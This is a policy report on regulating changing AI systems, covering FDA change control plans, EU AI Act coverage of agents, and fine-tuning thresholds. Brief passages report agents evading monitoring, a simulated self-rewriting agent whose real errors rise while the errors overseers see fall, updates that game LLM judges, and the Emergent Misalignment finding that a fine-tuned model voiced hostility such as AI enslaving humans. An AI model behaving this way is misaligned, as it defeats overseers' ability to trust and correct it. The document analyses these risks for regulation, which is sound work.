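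Defenders of the plans reply that the limits make advance approval safe. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a US society of surgeons, presents the plans as a way to avoid regulatory bottlenecks without giving up oversight. Fibresolve also shows that a plan can include a new type of neural network and new patient data. The reply is convincing for products with a stable task, where a manufacturer usually knows which improvements it wants, but not for products that are valuable because they adapt in ways nobody has specified.

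Something other than narrowness may explain why so few manufacturers use plans. Dabek and colleagues found that companies with differing levels of experience had obtained them, and concluded that other barriers remain unidentified (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). Some companies may prefer to submit a new application when they need one.

### Public detail and differences between hospitals

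A hospital that buys a device with a plan often cannot find out how the device might change. Dabek and colleagues looked for four elements in the public information on each plan: a list of modifications, a protocol, a way of notifying users and an impact assessment. They found all four for 72% of the plans. The radiology review used a stricter eight-point scale. The average score was 5, and some devices scored 0. The public summaries included no description of continuous performance monitoring and no level of drift that would trigger retraining.

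The FDA sees much more than the public does, so a detail missing from a summary may still be in the plan. Manufacturers also have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets. But a sensitivity floor or a retraining schedule reveals little about how a model works, and hospitals need both to decide how closely to watch an update. It therefore seems reasonable to make standard public reporting a condition of authorisation, as the radiology review proposes.

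Differences between hospitals are harder to deal with. Suppose 350 of the 400 collapsed lungs in the image reader's test come from large city hospitals and 50 from a rural hospital. After an update, the reader finds 332 of the city cases and 38 of the rural ones. Overall sensitivity is 92.5%, which is enough to pass, but at the rural hospital it is only 76%.

The FDA asks for test data that represent the intended patients, generally from several sites, and for checks on important subgroups. A manufacturer could also set a separate minimum sensitivity for each hospital. That would take far more data, because 50 cases are too few to measure sensitivity precisely. Adapting the model to each hospital might improve results, but the manufacturer would then have hundreds of versions to test. For small hospitals, monitoring after release may be the only practical check.

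### Could the method work for general-purpose AI?

The FDA is considering how to apply its method to generative AI. As of June 2026 it did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device, but in March it gave a patient-facing application from RecovryAI "breakthrough" status, which brings closer contact with reviewers. In August it published a discussion paper, which is not guidance, with 26 questions for manufacturers and the public. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that some of the discussion paper's ideas for monitoring devices after sale may require new legal powers.

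One issue in the paper is that a device may change when another company updates the language model inside it. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the options range from keeping internal records of such changes to obtaining FDA authorisation before making them. Change control plans are one possible mechanism. Model developers could also give the FDA a confidential file about their model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that the device manufacturer would still have to show that its own product was safe.

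Testing is also difficult because a patient's question may have many acceptable answers, whereas a collapsed lung is either present or absent. Developers increasingly use a second language model as a judge to score the answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on plans sets no thresholds for validating such judges. The paper proposes that manufacturers obtain an independent clinical evaluation of any update that a judge has helped to select. This would be slower and more expensive than automatic scoring, but without it an update could pass only because the system had learned to produce answers that the judge scores highly.

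The method should carry over fairly well to a narrow product built on a general-purpose model. A hiring tool, for example, has a defined task, and its provider can keep a fixed set of old applications for testing, although people disagree more about who is a good applicant than about whether a lung has collapsed. A general-purpose chatbot has no comparable intended use to limit the plan and no single measure for which to set a minimum score. Its developer could commit to releasing only versions that pass certain safety tests, but those tests would cover only a small part of what people do with the chatbot.

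Even for a narrow product, the provider must be able to refuse an update. The maker of the image reader can keep the previous version because it controls the model. A company that rents a language model may not be able to if the supplier withdraws the old version on a fixed date. Its plan would need either a contract that keeps the old version available long enough to test the new one or a second model that has already passed the tests.

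## Are AI agents with tools and memory covered?

Many companies that rent a language model use it to build an AI agent, which carries out several steps with outside tools and often keeps notes for next time. Such agents are AI systems under the EU and OECD definitions, even though neither text defines the word "agent". Which duties apply to them is less certain, because most duties under the AI Act depend on the purpose the provider states for a system, and an agent can end up doing work outside that purpose.

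### Agents under the EU and OECD definitions

Suppose the software company turns its hiring tool into an agent. An employer types "find us an accountant by March", and the agent posts an advertisement, reads the applications, looks people up online, ranks them and books interviews in the recruiters' calendars. It also keeps notes on which applicants each recruiter liked. It meets every part of the EU definition:

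| Part of the definition | In the hiring agent |
|---|---|
| Machine-based system | A language model and the software that connects it to email, calendars and the web |
| Varying levels of autonomy | It completes most steps alone but waits for approval before rejecting anyone |
| Possible adaptiveness after deployment | Its notes affect later rankings |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | The employer wants an accountant by March |
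| Infers how to generate outputs | The model works out each step from the request, the applications and the results of earlier steps |
| Outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments | It sends emails and changes calendars |

The OECD's 2023 wording has the same elements, so it also covers agents with tools and memory. Nannini and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a similar comparison in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. An agent without memory would also qualify, because adaptiveness is optional.

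The reference to outputs has caused some doubt. The EU lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky warned that the definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (2025). The definition lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, but the words "such as" leave the list open, and an agent acts by producing an output. For example, to book an interview, the model writes a command and the calendar software executes it.

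The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* also says the existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents". An agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model and has an interface, which makes the whole product an AI system. The rules for models therefore apply to the company that developed the model, and the rules for systems apply to the company that built the agent. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

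Some products sold as agents may not count as AI. An automated workflow falls outside the Act if people wrote every rule it follows, such as "forward any application that mentions an accounting qualification", no matter how many steps it completes alone.

### How official bodies describe agents

The OECD's February 2026 working paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, compares existing descriptions of agents with the parts of the OECD's definition of an AI system. PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is* reports that all 18 sources the OECD reviewed mentioned objectives and outputs, but only four mentioned data or input. Adaptiveness appeared often but not in every source. So, as with other AI systems, people do not agree that an agent has to change through use.

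The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a summary of the paper, distinguishes AI agents from agentic AI. It describes an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy and uses tools as needed. "Agentic AI" generally means several coordinated agents that divide up a complex task and work on it over a longer period with little supervision. The hiring agent is a single agent, but if the company replaced it with coordinated agents for advertising, screening and scheduling, the new system would be agentic AI in this sense.

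The paper also describes four levels of autonomy in taking action, which PPC Land summarises:

| Level | Who decides | In the hiring agent |
|---|---|---|
| No action | The system recommends, and a person decides whether to act | It suggests a salary range |
| Low | The system acts only after a person approves | It drafts rejections and waits |
| Medium | The system acts unless a person stops it | It invites applicants after an hour's delay |
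| High | The system acts without human involvement | It books rooms and updates calendars |

An agent can be at all four levels at once, so an overseer would learn little from a single rating for the whole product. The levels are more useful when a provider applies them to each type of action.

The OECD separates autonomy from "agency", by which it means the capacity to form goals independently, reason over long periods and adapt a strategy. Agency in this sense is close to what ISO/IEC 22989 calls autonomy.

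Regulators have mostly described agents in guidance. *The Future of Agentic AI*, from the DRCF, which brings together the British regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications, describes agentic systems as able to assess goals, plan work and take actions that affect the real world. In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority published 71 pages on how data protection law applies to agents. Nannini and colleagues report that the US standards agency NIST started an initiative on agent standards in the same month, after asking the public about security threats and how to manage agents' identities. They also expected the amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 to define agents, but the 2025 draft does not.

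In April 2026, US banking regulators revised their guidance on how banks should manage the risks of models and stated that it does not cover generative or agentic AI, as Akhtyamov (2026) points out in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*. A bank that replaces a conventional credit model with an agent could therefore be using a system outside the guidance for a task that was previously covered.

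A separate legal definition of agents could also leave gaps. *Mind the Gap* (2026) surveys eleven laws and policy frameworks on four continents, including the AI Act and the OECD's recommendation. It argues that poor definitions of agentic AI recur across them and create safe harbours for the design choices that determine whether an agent causes harm. For example, if a law defined agents as systems with stored memory, a company could avoid the law by having its agent reread old emails every morning. The AI Act's general definition avoids that problem because it does not depend on a particular design. But it determines only whether the Act applies to an agent, and most of the Act's requirements depend on whether the agent is high-risk.

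### A purpose that nobody chose

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI, published in May 2026, a provider must decide before release whether its system is high-risk, based on the system's intended purpose. The hiring agent is easy to classify because the company sells it for recruitment, but a general office assistant is much harder.

Schnurr describes a chat assistant, built on a general-purpose model, that its supplier does not sell as a high-risk system. In one version, a company uses the assistant to build a tool that filters CVs and returns a ranked shortlist, so it has clearly given the assistant a high-risk purpose and takes on the provider's duties. In another version, the company offers the assistant to all its employees. Recruiters still rank applicants themselves, but they ask the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills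 and degrees. Schnurr considers it unclear whether this use is close enough to recruitment decisions to count as high-risk.

The supplier then adds tools and planning, and the company connects the assistant to its internal systems. The assistant can now do high-risk work that nobody deployed it to do. Suppose a manager writes, "Set up interviews for the accountant job on Thursday." The shared mailbox contains 60 applications, and Thursday has six free slots. The assistant has to choose six people, so it ranks the applicants, even though the manager thought of this as a scheduling task.

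Under Article 25 of the Act, a company can become a provider by changing a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. Schnurr calls the relevant provision "not well-suited" to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour. The supplier added the tools, the company connected the mailbox and the manager made the request, but none of them decided that the assistant should select job applicants. The assistant also never needed an initial conformity assessment, so there is none to compare the new behaviour with.

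The company's decision to connect the recruitment mailbox is the strongest candidate for a deliberate change. The company knew what the mailbox contained and could have withheld access. But assistants are useful largely because they can read a company's files and messages. If every such connection made the company a provider of high-risk AI, many ordinary office users would have to carry out conformity assessments. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could conflict with the Act's aim of matching duties to risk.

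A company may not know which agents its staff use. PPC Land reports that the Spanish authority uses the term "BYOAgentic" for employees building agents with simple online tools outside the company's formal controls. In that case, a single recruiter might decide to connect a mailbox to an agent.

The European Commission's draft guidelines place more of the burden on the supplier. If the supplier presents its assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses and the assistant counts as high-risk. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service is not enough if the supplier's advertising promotes that use. To avoid the high-risk requirements for the whole product, the supplier has to exclude high-risk uses clearly in all its materials.

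Most suppliers will probably exclude high-risk uses such as recruitment from their assistant's intended purpose, which creates another gap. If a customer then uses the assistant to choose applicants for interviews, that is at most "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act requires providers to manage the risks of such misuse only for high-risk systems, and the supplier has kept its assistant out of that category by excluding recruitment.

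Technical limits would make the exclusion more credible. Nannini and colleagues advise suppliers of general agent platforms to restrict the intended purpose both in contracts and in the software, or to design for the most strictly regulated use they can foresee. They note that a written instruction such as "do not delete files" is not a security control, because the model may not follow it. The connecting software should instead withhold the ability to delete files. In the example, it could hide the recruitment mailbox from the assistant. An applicant might still send a CV directly to the manager, but the assistant would not be able to sort through all 60 applications by default.

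### Linked agents as one system

A provider might try to avoid the high-risk requirements by splitting a product into parts. The hiring company could sell separate agents for filing applications, summarising them, scoring them and booking interviews. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, so the company might claim that only the scoring agent is high-risk.

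The European Commission rejects this approach in its draft guidelines. If several AI systems form part of a more complex one, and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, they count as a single system for classification, and an exemption for one part no longer applies. The draft explicitly extends this rule to agentic systems that "coordinate and interact through linked actions", as long as they serve an intended high-risk purpose together.

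A part can remain exempt if it is separable and does not shape the information used in the decision. An agent that only stores applications in folders could qualify. The summarising agent probably could not, because anything it leaves out never reaches the scoring agent. Even the filing agent would be hard to exempt if it discarded applications in unusual formats.

Adding human approval doesn't take the product out of the high-risk category either. Under the draft, human involvement cannot change what a system is for, so a recruiter's approval of each shortlist doesn't affect how an agent that ranks applicants is classified. Human involvement can help show that a system is exempt because it performs only a preparatory task, but any system that profiles people loses that exemption.

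The rule for linked systems works well against deliberately splitting a system into parts, because somebody has combined those parts for a purpose. It works less well when a general assistant finds and uses another company's screening agent while carrying out a request. Nobody configured that combination before sale, so there was no provider to classify it.

As of early December 2026, the draft guidelines do not appear to be final. The Commission extended its consultation from 23 June to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists them as drafts alongside the postponed dates for high-risk systems. Even the final version will not bind courts, but authorities are likely to use it as a starting point.

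### Three kinds of change in an agent

An agent that is clearly high-risk from the start, such as the hiring agent, can still move away from the behaviour its provider assessed. *AI Agents Under EU Law* distinguishes three ways this can happen and relates each to the test for substantial modification:

| Kind of change | In the hiring agent | Consequence according to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated adaptation | It chooses between web search and its applicant database, or retrieves the employer's hiring policy | Not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it |
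| Continuous learning | Recruiters' choices update the model's weights | Possibly a substantial modification if the assessment did not cover it |
| Emergent drift | Its notes build up until it favours applicants from certain employers | Unclear, because the provider may be unable to tell whether the agent is still within the assessed limits |

Emergent drift also includes an agent finding new uses for its tools and combining them to do tasks that its documentation doesn't cover. For example, an agent with web search and a calendar might start checking applicants' social media for holiday plans before offering interview dates. The provider tested both tools, but not this use of them.

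The categories overlap because they combine how a change happens with whether the provider expected it. Retrieving a document counts as anticipated adaptation, while memory that builds up over many sessions counts as drift. But an agent uses its memory by retrieving notes, so each retrieval can be expected even when the gradual result is not. In practice, the classification depends on how precisely the provider has limited what the agent may write to memory.

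A provider could bring some memory within the planned changes by setting such limits. The hiring agent might store only job requirements and recruiters' available times, delete each note after 90 days, and never record an opinion about an applicant. The provider could then test the agent with different sets of permitted notes before sale. Even harmless-looking notes can have side effects, which the limits make easier to find but do not rule out. For example, an agent that remembers that a recruiter prefers interviews at 8 a.m. may rank parents with small children lower because they ask for later times.

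Nannini and colleagues propose that providers save dated copies of an agent's memory, list of tools and operating rules. This would help engineers distinguish lasting changes in the agent from random variation in a language model's responses to the same request. Suppose the agent shortlists a test applicant in 70 of 100 runs in March and in 40 of 100 in June. An engineer could restore the March memory and repeat the test. If the number returns to about 70, changes in the memory probably caused the drop.

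Occasional checks may also be too slow. The paper cites Rath's study of multi-agent systems, in which behaviour declined measurably but not at a steady rate. An agent could look stable for several months and then change considerably between two reviews.

### Can a provider sell an agent whose drift nobody can trace?

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift legally "cannot currently be placed on the EU market". They reason that a provider must show that its system meets the requirements for human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring after sale, and cannot show this if the agent may have undetectably moved outside the limits of its assessment.

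The conclusion is wrong as a statement about current law. The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, as the European Commission confirms in its answer on agents. No AI system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, according to a document from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments. The requirements did not apply when the paper appeared in April 2026 either. Nannini and colleagues are more careful in their methods section, where they call the requirements binding for systems sold "after the applicable dates". An agent first sold before those dates may benefit from the grace period for older products.

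The argument is much stronger for agents that the requirements will cover from December 2027, but it depends on the meaning of "untraceable". A provider may be unable to explain how thousands of notes interact and still be able to measure their effect. If it tests the agent's rankings every night and restores older notes whenever the results leave the planned limits, it has a reasonable case that the agent complies. It has no such case if it can't detect changes in the agent's behaviour at all, so the conclusion should be limited to agents of that kind.

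The Act requires human oversight measures to be appropriate and proportionate, so a person may need to approve each rejection of an applicant but not each calendar search. The paper acknowledges this requirement in one footnote, but another says that providers can comply only if their software routes every proposed action to a defined level of human oversight and records the person's decision. This is too strict as a general rule. Records still matter, particularly because some agents have learned to evade monitoring.

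Providers of hiring agents assess their own compliance without an outside body, so a careless provider could still declare that its agent complies and sell it. Nannini and colleagues write that nobody has yet published adequate methods for demonstrating conformity when systems of several agents drift. Until better methods exist, a careful provider might have to switch off long-term memory or limit the agent to a fixed list of tools.

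### An experiment with self-rewriting agents

In a 2026 simulation, Akhtyamov showed how an agent can get worse while its visible results improve. The agent checked loan applicants for links to risky people or companies, and it learned from cases that human analysts had reviewed. It could rewrite its own instructions and the logic of its tools, but its model's weights were supposed to stay fixed.

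At first, the correct rule was to flag a case if it involved a relevant type of warning and an ownership stake of at least 25%. The rule changed after 70% of the 23,000 cases. The new rule raised the ownership threshold in some runs, excluded certain warnings in others, and required the agent to calculate ownership through a chain of companies in the rest. For example, someone who owns 50% of a firm that owns 40% of the applicant has an effective stake of 20%. The old check used only the first 50%, so it flagged the case unnecessarily. Akhtyamov tested three degrees of each change with ten random starting points each, for 90 runs in total.

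The analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, so they saw all the false alarms and few of the missed cases. This is dangerous because the agent can seem to improve while making more errors. Suppose it raises 100 false alarms and misses 20 risky cases. The analysts see the 100 false alarms and about one missed case. The agent then relaxes its check, which cuts false alarms to 10 but raises missed cases to 200. The analysts now see 10 false alarms and about 10 missed cases, so the errors they see have fallen from about 101 to 20, while the actual total has risen from 120 to 210.

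In one version of the experiment, the agent accepted any rewrite that reduced visible errors. It accepted 309 harmful changes across the 90 runs, and in 49 runs it ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. When certain warnings no longer counted, the agent missed an average of 79.7% of those cases at the middle degree of change, even though it raised no more false alarms than a correctly updated agent.

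In another version, each rewrite was tested on past cases that Akhtyamov had relabelled under the new rule. To pass, it had to reduce errors by a statistically significant amount and cause errors in no more than 0.5% of the cases the agent had previously got right. Of the 7,449 rewrites the agent proposed, 144 passed, and none of those increased errors on a separate set of past cases. For the middle degree of each change, the miss rate stayed at about 1.9%, the same as for the correctly updated agent.

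The test rejected every change when Akhtyamov kept the old labels, because a correct adaptation to the new rule counted as a mistake under the old one. It also blocked the right repair in half the runs with the most extreme change to ownership calculations. Someone therefore has to update the test when the rules change, and a strict limit on new errors can keep an outdated agent in use.

The experiment used synthetic data and no language models. A simple program acted as the agent, and another picked changes at random from a prepared list. The results show how partial feedback can favour harmful changes, but not how often a real agent would make them. The same thing could easily happen in hiring. Recruiters interview the people an agent recommends and rarely look at those it rejects, so they would notice if it recommended a weak candidate but not if it rejected a strong one.

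The provider could describe the permitted rewrites and the acceptance test in its initial assessment, which would make the rewrites similar to the predetermined changes that the AI Act exempts. That exemption requires a system to "continue to learn", which the agent may not do because its weights stay fixed. The provider could still argue, as with yearly retraining, that it had planned the changes.

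### Are technology-neutral rules enough?

*AI Agents Under EU Law* quotes The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, as concluding that the technical standards for the AI Act "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". A policy committee of the computing association ACM raised similar concerns about oversight in October 2025. The opposing argument is that legislators defined AI by what it does so that they would not have to amend the Act for every new design. The requirements for accuracy, security and human oversight will cover high-risk agents just as they will cover any other high-risk system.

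The general wording works well for deciding whether agents count as AI. It does not explain how a provider should test one, and on that point The Future Society's doubts are more convincing. Nannini and colleagues, who largely defend the neutral approach, found that recent catalogues of attacks on agents came too late for the January 2026 working draft of the cybersecurity standard. They also criticise a draft ISO guide on human oversight for assuming that one system presents separate results to a person for review. When one agent delegates work to five others, a person may see only the final result. The standards bodies have publicly recognised these problems and may still address them in the unfinished standards.

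Better standards for high-risk systems would not help with agents outside that category, such as a personal assistant that answers email and books travel. The AI Act's transparency rules and its bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation do apply to such an assistant, and the developer of the underlying model may have to manage risks from agentic use if the model is among the most capable. But Nannini and colleagues conclude that the EU's general law on consumer product safety probably does not cover software sold on its own. The Cyber Resilience Act does cover it, but targets attacks and security flaws. No EU safety law clearly requires the provider to test before sale whether the assistant, without being attacked, might cancel the wrong flight because of its own old notes.

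## Who is responsible for a model that someone else has fine-tuned?

Companies that build agents, hiring tools and other products on someone else's language model often fine-tune it. EU law has two sets of rules for deciding whether this makes them providers. For high-risk AI systems, Article 25 of the AI Act transfers the provider's duties to any company that rebrands a system, substantially modifies it or gives it a high-risk purpose. For general-purpose AI models, the European Commission looks mainly at how much computation the modification took, and its threshold is hundreds of thousands of times higher than the amount ordinary fine-tuning uses.

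An employer that fine-tunes the language model in its hiring tool could therefore become the provider of the tool but not of the model. The employer would have to show that the tool meets the high-risk requirements, but nobody would have a clear duty to examine how else the fine-tuning had changed the model.

### Becoming the provider of a high-risk system

Under the current text, which the EU publishes in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes over the provider's duties in three situations:

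| Provision | What the company does | In hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Article 25(1)(a) | Puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market or in use | A recruitment agency resells the tool under its own brand |
| Article 25(1)(b) | Substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk | An employer fine-tunes the tool on its own past hires |
| Article 25(1)(c) | Changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk | An employer uses a general chatbot to rank applicants |

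Only the first provision lets the companies decide by contract who holds the provider's obligations. The recruitment agency can leave them with the original vendor, but an employer that substantially modifies the tool cannot. The employer could still pay the vendor to do the work.

Fine-tuning on past hires would probably be a substantial modification, because it can change the tool's accuracy and fairness. The main exception is when the vendor offers fine-tuning as a feature and has assessed in advance which data customers may use and how much the results may change.

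A company can change a model's purpose without making any technical change. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, give the example of an HR department that uses ChatGPT for the initial screening of a few candidates. In their view, the company immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if staff check the result by hand and use no AI in the rest of the process. They consider the rule clear and think companies can easily avoid triggering it.

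Ranking applicants clearly counts as a sensitive use under the Act, but supporting work is harder to classify. Schnurr describes university teachers who use a chatbot to draft exam questions and sample solutions, then grade students' answers by hand against those solutions. Education is also on the Act's list of sensitive uses, but Schnurr finds it hard to determine whether the chatbot's role is close enough to grading to count.

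### What the original provider still owes

When another company takes over, the original provider stops being the provider of "that specific AI system". It presumably remains responsible for the unmodified copies that its other customers use. It must also cooperate with the new provider. The AI Act Service Desk marks this part of Article 25 as amended in 2026, and it now lists three kinds of help:

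- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and ways in which the system fails
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The original provider does not owe this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception is useful to the maker of a general chatbot, but not to the vendor of a hiring tool, because a hiring tool is high-risk from the start. An employer that uses a chatbot to rank applicants could therefore take on all the provider's duties without any right to the documents it needs to fulfil them. This should discourage careful employers from using chatbots this way.

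Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a part for it, such as an AI model, to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other assistance the provider will receive. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose AI models are not, even if the model is open-source. This is awkward because anyone can download an open model without contacting its developer, who may never learn that a high-risk system contains it.

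### The one-third threshold for models

The Act has no equivalent of Article 25 for general-purpose AI models. A recital mentions that companies may modify or fine-tune models into new ones, but the Act does not specify when a company that does this becomes a provider. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's guide for companies, treats who bears the burden of compliance as an open question.

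Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification takes more than a third of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) used to train the original model.

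For many large language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of operations, *P* the number of parameters (mostly weights) and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token, with two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Suppose the hiring tool contains a model with 70 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The employer fine-tunes the model on 10,000 past applications of about 1,000 tokens each, about 10 million tokens in total.

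| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Threshold | A third of the original training | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × 70 billion × 10 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |

The threshold is 500,000 times the computation that the fine-tuning takes. Running at half its peak speed, one Nvidia H100, a chip that companies commonly use for training, would finish the fine-tuning in under two and a half hours but would take about 1.2 million hours to reach the threshold. To reach it, the employer would have to train on a third as many tokens as the original developer did, because both calculations use the same number of parameters. That is 5 trillion tokens, or 5 billion applications.

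A company that fine-tunes a model often doesn't know how much computation the original developer used. If it can't estimate the figure either, the European Commission uses a third of a legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (a third of 10²⁵) for models with systemic risk, the category for the most advanced models, and about 3.3 × 10²² (a third of 10²³) for other general-purpose models.

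The substitute values are usually stricter. If the original figure were unknown, the threshold for the 70-billion-parameter model would fall from 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²², a factor of 63. The employer's fine-tuning would still be nearly 8,000 times too small to reach it. A company planning a much larger fine-tuning run would have a reason to ask the developer for the figure or to estimate it. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error.

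### Who did the training, and what follows

Under the guidelines, whether further training creates a new model depends on who does it as well as how much they do. Any further training by the original developer, or on its behalf, belongs to the life cycle of the same model, even after release. A developer could therefore double the training of its model without creating a new one in the Commission's sense, while a customer who did the same would become the provider of a new model. The developer must still keep its documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing the risks.

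Fine-tuning through a developer's online service makes this distinction less clear. The employer chooses and uploads the data, but the developer's computers run the training and store the resulting weights. The European Commission decides such cases individually and considers control over the weights an important factor. This factor would often make the developer responsible, even though it may know little about the data.

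A company that does cross the threshold has limited duties if the original model had no systemic risk. Its technical documentation need only describe the modification, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content need only cover the data it added. A company based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If the original model did have systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too. The company must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

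The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to fine providers of models since August 2026. As of early December, it does not appear to have amended the threshold. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026, but this is probably a mistake, since the original guidelines are dated 18 July 2025.

### Why the Commission chose computation

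The European Commission wanted a criterion that many companies could check without much work. Computation combines the size of a model and the amount of training data into a single number, which a company can estimate without testing what the model can do. The Commission admits that this number is an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities.

The Commission made the threshold relative because training on the same data takes more computation for a larger model. A fixed number would have affected companies that modify large models sooner than those that modify small ones. The Commission also expects a modification above the threshold to involve a lot of new data, which is relevant to copyright. For advanced models, it expects such a modification to change the risks in ways the original developer could not reasonably foresee. This implies that developers of the most advanced models should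 foresee the effects of smaller modifications, although the Commission doesn't explain how.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". The Commission may change its approach as companies spend more on modifying models.

The final rule also leaves a gap that the Commission had considered closing. Hacker and Holweg describe a proposal from the consultation under which a company would also have become a provider if its modification pushed the combined computation past 10²⁵ operations, the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁴ operations and another company adds 2 × 10²⁴, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁵. Under the final guidelines' criterion for modifiers, the second company would not become a provider, because it added less than a third of the original computation.

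### Small amounts of training, large effects

A threshold based on computation works well only if small modifications have small effects, and experiments show that they sometimes have large ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. When asked selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

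If we assume 300 tokens per example, the training set would contain 1.8 million tokens. Training the hiring tool's 70-billion-parameter model on them would take about 7.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, and the threshold is nearly three million times higher.

The researchers also trained a version on the same insecure code, but changed the users' requests to give a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching. This version did not develop the broader problem. Training each version took almost the same amount of computation, so no threshold based on computation could have separated them.

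The 20% figure does not describe everyday use, because the researchers selected the questions. Most companies also fine-tune on far more ordinary data. But a company may not know what its data will teach a model, and Choi and colleagues' repeated training runs showed that chance can also affect the result.

### Measuring behaviour instead

In October 2025, the Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, published an alternative by outside experts. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing a model's behaviour before and after a modification. The proposal is not the Commission's position.

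Their preferred method scores each model in four broad areas of ability, such as comprehension and quantitative reasoning, and adds up the differences between the scores before and after fine-tuning. Suppose a model originally scores 3, 4, 3 and 4, and after fine-tuning it scores 3, 4, 2 and 3. The differences add up to 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. If regulators had set the limit at 1.5, the fine-tuned version would count as a new model.

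Adding up the differences is useful for models that change gradually. If two successive updates each lower the same score by 1, the total distance is 2, the same as for a single update that lowers it by 2. If the second update instead reverses the first, the distance is zero, and the model again counts as the original.

The other method compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions and corrects for agreement by chance. For example, two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree by chance on about 65.3% of them (0.8 × 0.8 for correct answers, plus 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ for identical mistakes). If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71, where 1 means complete agreement. If they agree on only 70%, their similarity is about 0.13, even though each model is still 80% accurate.

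This difference would matter in a hiring tool, because two equally accurate versions can shortlist different people. Pacchiardi and colleagues still prefer the ability scores for general-purpose models, because the results of comparing answers depend heavily on which questions the tester chooses.

The ability scores also have a serious weakness. A model that has become hostile or stopped refusing dangerous requests may understand and reason as well as before, so the preferred method could classify it as the same model. The researchers suggest also measuring a model's tendencies, which would be the most important addition for safety, but they leave this to future work.

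They also do not set a threshold, which they regard as a policy choice. Testing every modified model would be a moderate burden, so they suggest experiments to test whether simpler measures, such as the amount of computation or data, predict changes in behaviour. The relationship probably differs between methods, and removing a skill is much easier than adding one.

They also know of no technique for setting reliable limits in advance on how far planned fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon. This is another reason to test each new version, as the FDA expects device manufacturers to do.

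### Combining computation with a check of the consequences

Hacker and Holweg divide modifications into insubstantial ones, substantial ones and those that create an entirely new model. They would keep the one-third threshold but add a "consequence scan", in which the modifying company works out what could go wrong. The company would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or found major risks in the scan.

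Their examples show how the same technique can fall on either side:

| Modification | Commission's threshold | Hacker and Holweg's test |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data | Far below it | Insubstantial |
| Fine-tuning on a small dataset with skewed demographic data | Far below it | Substantial if it creates a serious risk of discrimination |
| Retrieval from an ordinary company archive | Does not apply | Insubstantial |
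| Retrieval from a nuclear oversight agency's documents | Does not apply | Probably substantial |
| An ordinary system prompt | Does not apply | Insubstantial |
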